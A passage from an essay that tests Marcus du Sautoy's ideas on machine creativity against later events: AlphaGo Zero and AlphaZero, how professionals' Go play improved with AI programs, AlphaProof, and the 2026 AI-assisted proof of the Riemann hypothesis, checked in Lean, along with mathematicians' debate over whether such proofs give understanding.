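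Du Sautoy also uses creativity as evidence of consciousness. He sees nothing magical in consciousness, so he thinks machines could become conscious, and he expects the change to come suddenly, like water turning to steam. He told Acumen that people will recognise it from the machine's creative output, when the machine starts needing to tell us that something is going on inside. But if a machine has to be conscious before its work counts as its own, an observer cannot first establish that the work is its own and then infer consciousness from it. The observer would need some way to tell a machine that wants to describe its inner life from one that has learned to imitate people describing theirs.

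Du Sautoy hopes that a conscious machine's stories would let people understand what it is like to be that machine, and so ease their fears of a hostile AI. He also hopes that human stories could make such a machine more sympathetic to us. In the Penn interview he described a research project that trained an AI on how people tell stories and then let it choose a path through a branching plot. The AI avoided the horrific options and took a path that people responded to. This is weak evidence, since choosing a humane plot is much easier than behaving humanely.

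He also recalled that the novelist Ian McEwan responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by asking whether the hijackers could have gone through with them if they had imagined themselves into the minds of the passengers. The example weakens his hope as much as it supports it, because the hijackers were conscious and able to tell and understand stories, yet they still carried out the attacks.

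## How his reading fared in Go and in mathematics, 2017 to 2026

AlphaGo first learned from human games, so Move 37 could not show how far a program would get without them. In October 2017 DeepMind published its results for AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules of Go and at first played at random.

### Learning without human games

AlphaGo Zero replaced AlphaGo's policy and value networks with a single neural network. For each move of a self-play game, it ran a tree search of 1,600 simulations guided by that network and favoured the moves that the search had tried most often. After the game, training adjusted the network's move probabilities to match how often the search had tried each move, and its estimate of the winner to match the actual result. The search usually picked better moves than the network would have on its own, so learning from the search improved the network, which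 in turn improved later searches.

After three days of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat the version Lee had faced by 100 games to nil. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that after a longer training run, it won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie. For comparison, DeepMind trained a similar network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves more accurately but played worse.

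AlphaGo Zero strengthens du Sautoy's case on the last condition of his Lovelace test, which concerns coders and data sets. It had no human games to draw on, so only the people who designed its training could share the credit.

AlphaZero applied the same method to Go, chess and shogi, the Japanese form of chess. In the results DeepMind published in 2018, it won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, and it beat AlphaGo Zero in 61 per cent of their games. Du Sautoy was mistaken when he said in 2019 that AlphaZero had to learn the rules too. It began with "no prior knowledge other than the rules", according to Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*. Du Sautoy's description better fits MuZero, which DeepMind announced in November 2019. MuZero learned to predict the consequences of its own moves, and DeepMind told it only which moves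 were legal in the current position and how the game came out. It played all three games about as well as AlphaZero. The mistake hardly affects du Sautoy's argument, because exploratory creativity takes the rules as given.

AlphaGo Zero is harder to reconcile with his picture of the two peaks. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, David Silver says that over 40 days of training the program discovered the joseki that people use, which are standard sequences of moves in the corners, and only later dropped some of them for its own. If human Go were a separate, lower mountain, there is no particular reason a program starting from the valley would have climbed it first. It seems more likely that much of human play lay on the way up the higher one. The program did not learn everything in the order people do, though, since it learned ladders, which beginners learn early, only late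 in its training.

### Whether people followed

Professionals began borrowing from AlphaGo within about a year of the match. Baker and Fan describe several of these ideas, including the early 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters the opponent's corner at the point three lines from both edges. Players had long thought this unsuitable for the opening because the textbook continuation gave the opponent too much influence. AlphaGo left out some of the textbook exchanges, which kept the territory while giving away less influence. This illustrates the two peaks better than Move 37 does, because the invasion was poor with the old continuation and became good only when the continuation changed.

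By April 2017 at least one professional had tried the invasion in an official game. Zhou Ruiyang, a former world champion, said that with AlphaGo's example "no move is impossible to play anymore". But DeepMind chose that testimonial for its website, and a few borrowed openings do not prove that players in general improved.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues looked for a general improvement across more than 5.8 million moves by Go professionals from 1950 to 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choice. Human moves became significantly better after such programs arrived. Players also made more moves that had not appeared in earlier games, and these new moves became associated with better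 play.

Two other studies, which *Computers and chess masters* summarises, help to identify the cause. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of professional moves stayed fairly flat until early 2017, when a free program based on deep learning came out. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and in less than two years it levelled off about two percentage points above where it had been. This is the average gain on each move, and each player makes about a hundred moves in a game. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. The timing suggests that the Lee match did little by itself, since everybody had seen Move 37 by the end of March 2016 but play improved only when professionals could consult a program at home.

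The other study used South Korea's military service as a natural experiment. Players in the army had no access to the new software and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. Soldiers may have had less time to practise, so the lack of software may not explain the whole difference. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that players everywhere were improving regardless of the software.

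Some of the improvement is probably imitation. Since 2017, human players have chosen the same moves as a program like AlphaGo Zero much more often, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. A player who memorises a program's favourite openings will score well when a similar program evaluates the moves, even if the player doesn't understand them. Still, players who improved by copying would have reached the higher ground in du Sautoy's climbing metaphor.

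The best human Go players are much weaker than AlphaGo Zero. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives the program an Elo rating of 5,185 and notes that no human has passed 3,900. If the two scales are comparable, a player rated 3,900 would win only about one game in 1,600 against it. Ke Jie took the gap to mean that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

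People have since learned some of what only machines knew. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* uses Move 37 as its prominent example of such machine-only knowledge. That was fair for 2016, but Silver said in 2020 that people now think the move is reasonable and "part of Go knowledge". *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* reports that chess grandmasters, after seeing only a few examples, have likewise applied ideas that researchers extracted from a program. It also describes games as a rare case of machines reshaping how people solve problems.

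### Champions who cannot be first

Du Sautoy ended his chapter on the match gloomily, writing that with an unbeatable machine around, it seemed "almost pointless to want to aspire to be the world champion at Go". The Spectator's *A computer will never write the Brandenburg Concertos* (2019) replied that chess players had lived with unbeatable machines for more than a decade and still wanted to take the world title from Magnus Carlsen. The review added that Usain Bolt was still a phenomenon even though a robot on wheels can easily outrun a person.

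Seven months later Lee Sedol, who had lost to AlphaGo in 2016, retired at 36. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity he could not defeat, a thought close to du Sautoy's.

Lee's decision shows that the feeling was real, but few others seem to have acted on it. *Opening strategies* draws on 31,559 games that 1,852 people played between 2016 and 2024. It describes the programs as a boon to Go, because Lee's defeat made the game better known and players gained excellent teachers. The Spectator was right about the profession as a whole. Du Sautoy's remark describes a loss mainly for the few people who had hoped to find out how well anyone, or anything, could play.

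### What makes a theorem worth proving

Du Sautoy's deeper fear was for mathematics, where success is harder to measure. A Go program succeeds by winning, but a mathematical proof can be correct and still have no value. A computer could endlessly prove true statements that nobody wants, such as 1,000,003 + 2 = 1,000,005.

He found a version of this problem in programs that generate theorems. He wrote that one of them was "like a mindless machine cranking out mathematical muzak", a reference to the bland background music played in lifts and shops. He objected that the program produced true theorems but had no way to identify the ones that mattered.

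A program can avoid the problem if people choose the theorem for it. Software can then check the program's formal proof, which either passes or fails, much as a game of Go is either won or lost. DeepMind took this approach with AlphaProof, which Hassabis calls the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. AlphaProof combined language models with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search, so the link du Sautoy had drawn from Go to mathematics as an analogy also became a technical one. Together with another program, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

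### The proofs of 2026

By autumn 2026 AI was solving problems far harder than any set in competitions. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof, along with a version that a computer could check, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

The Riemann hypothesis followed in November. It dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are spread out, a story du Sautoy had told in *The Music of the Primes* (2003). Near a large number x, roughly one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these proportions gives an estimate of about 78,630 primes below a million; the true count is 78,498. If the hypothesis holds, the error in such an estimate is at most √x times a factor proportional to ln x. For a million, that limit is about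 550.

In its original form, the Riemann hypothesis is that the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, an infinite set of points, all lie on one line. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a research version of its model Claude tried and failed to prove this in August 2026, but unexpectedly improved a known result about what fraction of the zeros must lie on the line. As recently as July, forecasters had expected a full proof in the 2040s, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

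Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced one on 20 November after working on it with Claude for months. By his account, which Mowshowitz quotes, he came up with the plan to combine two quite different ideas and guided them both to the right setting, and then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Alpöge singles out the step in which the new proof imitates an idea of the mathematician Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov had proved a related statement, the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, by building a function that vanishes many times over at each of the points he wanted to count. This idea depends on taking derivatives, so it has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. The new proof instead uses a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum of length X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, which Alpöge thought would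 make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

Alpöge is praising his employer's product, and he is the main witness to who did what. But his account fits du Sautoy's guess about combinational creativity, because in it Alpöge chose what to combine and Claude took the combination further than he could.

The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for computer-checkable mathematics. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers spent the next day testing it. They confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly and that it compiles. They then used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. The communities declared "full confidence" that it is correct.

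Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that this may be mathematics' Move 37 moment. The comparison fits the shock and the way experts had to reconsider what machines could do. It fits the proof itself less well, because Move 37 was a single stone that anybody who knew Go could look at and argue about, while nobody has read the proof's 17 million lines. The √X suggestion is closer to Move 37, because it is one surprising choice that an expert could recognise as good.

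### Proof and understanding

Alpöge did not publish a conventional written proof. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, reports that the AI-generated draft ran to 250,000 pages, which he considered "slop". McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, as saying that for the moment "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had raised this concern two months earlier in a declaration, which Tao posted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but called solving them "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A famous problem used to be a good proxy because nobody could solve one without new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying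 and teaching. A machine can produce the solution without the rest of that process. The signatories feared that mass-producing "true/false" statements could destroy fertile ground. Their fear resembles du Sautoy's complaint about Muzak, except that people badly wanted these theorems.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argued in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that what counts as understanding has always changed. His best example is the classification of the finite simple groups, whose proof fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Du Sautoy uses this classification as his model of exploratory creativity, so he can hardly dismiss a proof just because no one person can absorb all of it. The classification does differ from a machine-written proof, because people wrote every part of it and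 somebody understood each part at the time.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further than the medallists and argue that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight, so the Lean code does not qualify. That seems too strict. Yates points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results by assuming the hypothesis was true. All of those results now hold, whether or not anyone understands why.

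So the proof already has some value. Du Sautoy's standard is whether it changes how mathematicians see things, and that will depend on what they can extract from the code. Alpöge expects massive simplification, probably soon, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

The proofs bear out the most concrete part of du Sautoy's worry. He had feared that a computer able to play Go might move on to mathematics, and ten years later a computer had proved the theorem he wrote a book about. But Riemann made the conjecture in 1859, and in du Sautoy's view making a conjecture is often more respected than proving it. It is still unclear whether a machine can pose a question that mathematicians will care about for 167 years, and whether they will find explaining machines' proofs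 as satisfying as finding their own.

### Du Sautoy after the book

Du Sautoy's tone became calmer after 2019. In the Goethe-Institut interview from about 2020, he compared AI to Galileo's telescope because it lets people see further than their bodies allow. He expected AI to take some creative jobs, such as writing music for corporate videos, but called the idea that algorithms might wipe people out "just a good Hollywood narrative".

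He gave no argument for that last remark, and those who disagree can now cite the Riemann proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI, argued after the announcement that the methods behind the proof should make AI good at anything people can test, including building better AI. Mowshowitz quotes him calling the hypothesis the "coal mine canary" that people had named in advance. The proof makes it harder to justify confidently dismissing the risk, though it is not evidence that a machine would want to harm anyone.

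The telescope comparison has held up better, with one difficulty. Cutts describes mathematicians as having been "telescope and astronomer in one". If AI becomes the telescope, people can remain the astronomers. But Galileo could see Jupiter's moons through his telescope, while the Riemann proof has so far shown mathematicians that a result is true without giving them much understanding of why.

In November 2024 du Sautoy told the New Statesman that "a mathematician is a storyteller". He was directing his own play about André Weil, who proved the Riemann hypothesis for curves in 1940. Alpöge's argument descends from that case, which was later proved again using Stepanov's method. By 2024 du Sautoy's public worry about mathematics had shifted to funding. Leicester University had closed its pure mathematics department in 2021, and he was campaigning for the subject. AI came up in the interview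 only as one of the things mathematics makes possible.

His next book, *Blueprints* (2025), is about the mathematical structures behind human art. Intelligence Squared's *Marcus du Sautoy on How Mathematics Shapes Creativity* advertises his May 2025 talk on why a creative mindset is vital for discovering new mathematics. He was still promoting the book in early 2026, when he said in the University of Cambridge's *Professor Marcus du Sautoy* that everyone has "a maths brain". Any public response he has made to the proofs of that autumn has attracted little notice. The proofs challenge his claim about mindset, because either Claude has something like a creative mindset or important new mathematics can come from a system without one.

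### Inventing the game

Hassabis, who had failed to persuade du Sautoy years earlier, marked the tenth anniversary of Move 37 with an essay in March 2026. He calls the move "a glimpse of AI's potential to think outside the box". He also calls it decisive, which later analysis of the game does not support. But he thinks "true original invention" would require a machine to go further and invent a game as deep, elegant and worthy of study as Go.

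This comes close to du Sautoy's transformational creativity, since the inventor of a game has to make the rules. The inventor also lacks the help that AlphaGo and Claude had. AlphaGo could learn from wins, and Alpöge could use Lean to check whether a proof was correct, but no score measures whether a new game is worth playing.

Inventing a game like Go is far too demanding a requirement for creativity in general. Lee Sedol never did it, and Boden puts only a few per cent of human creativity outside the exploratory and combinational kinds. The requirement would also take a long time to apply, because people discovered how deep Go was by playing it for centuries, and a machine's game would need players willing to do the same.
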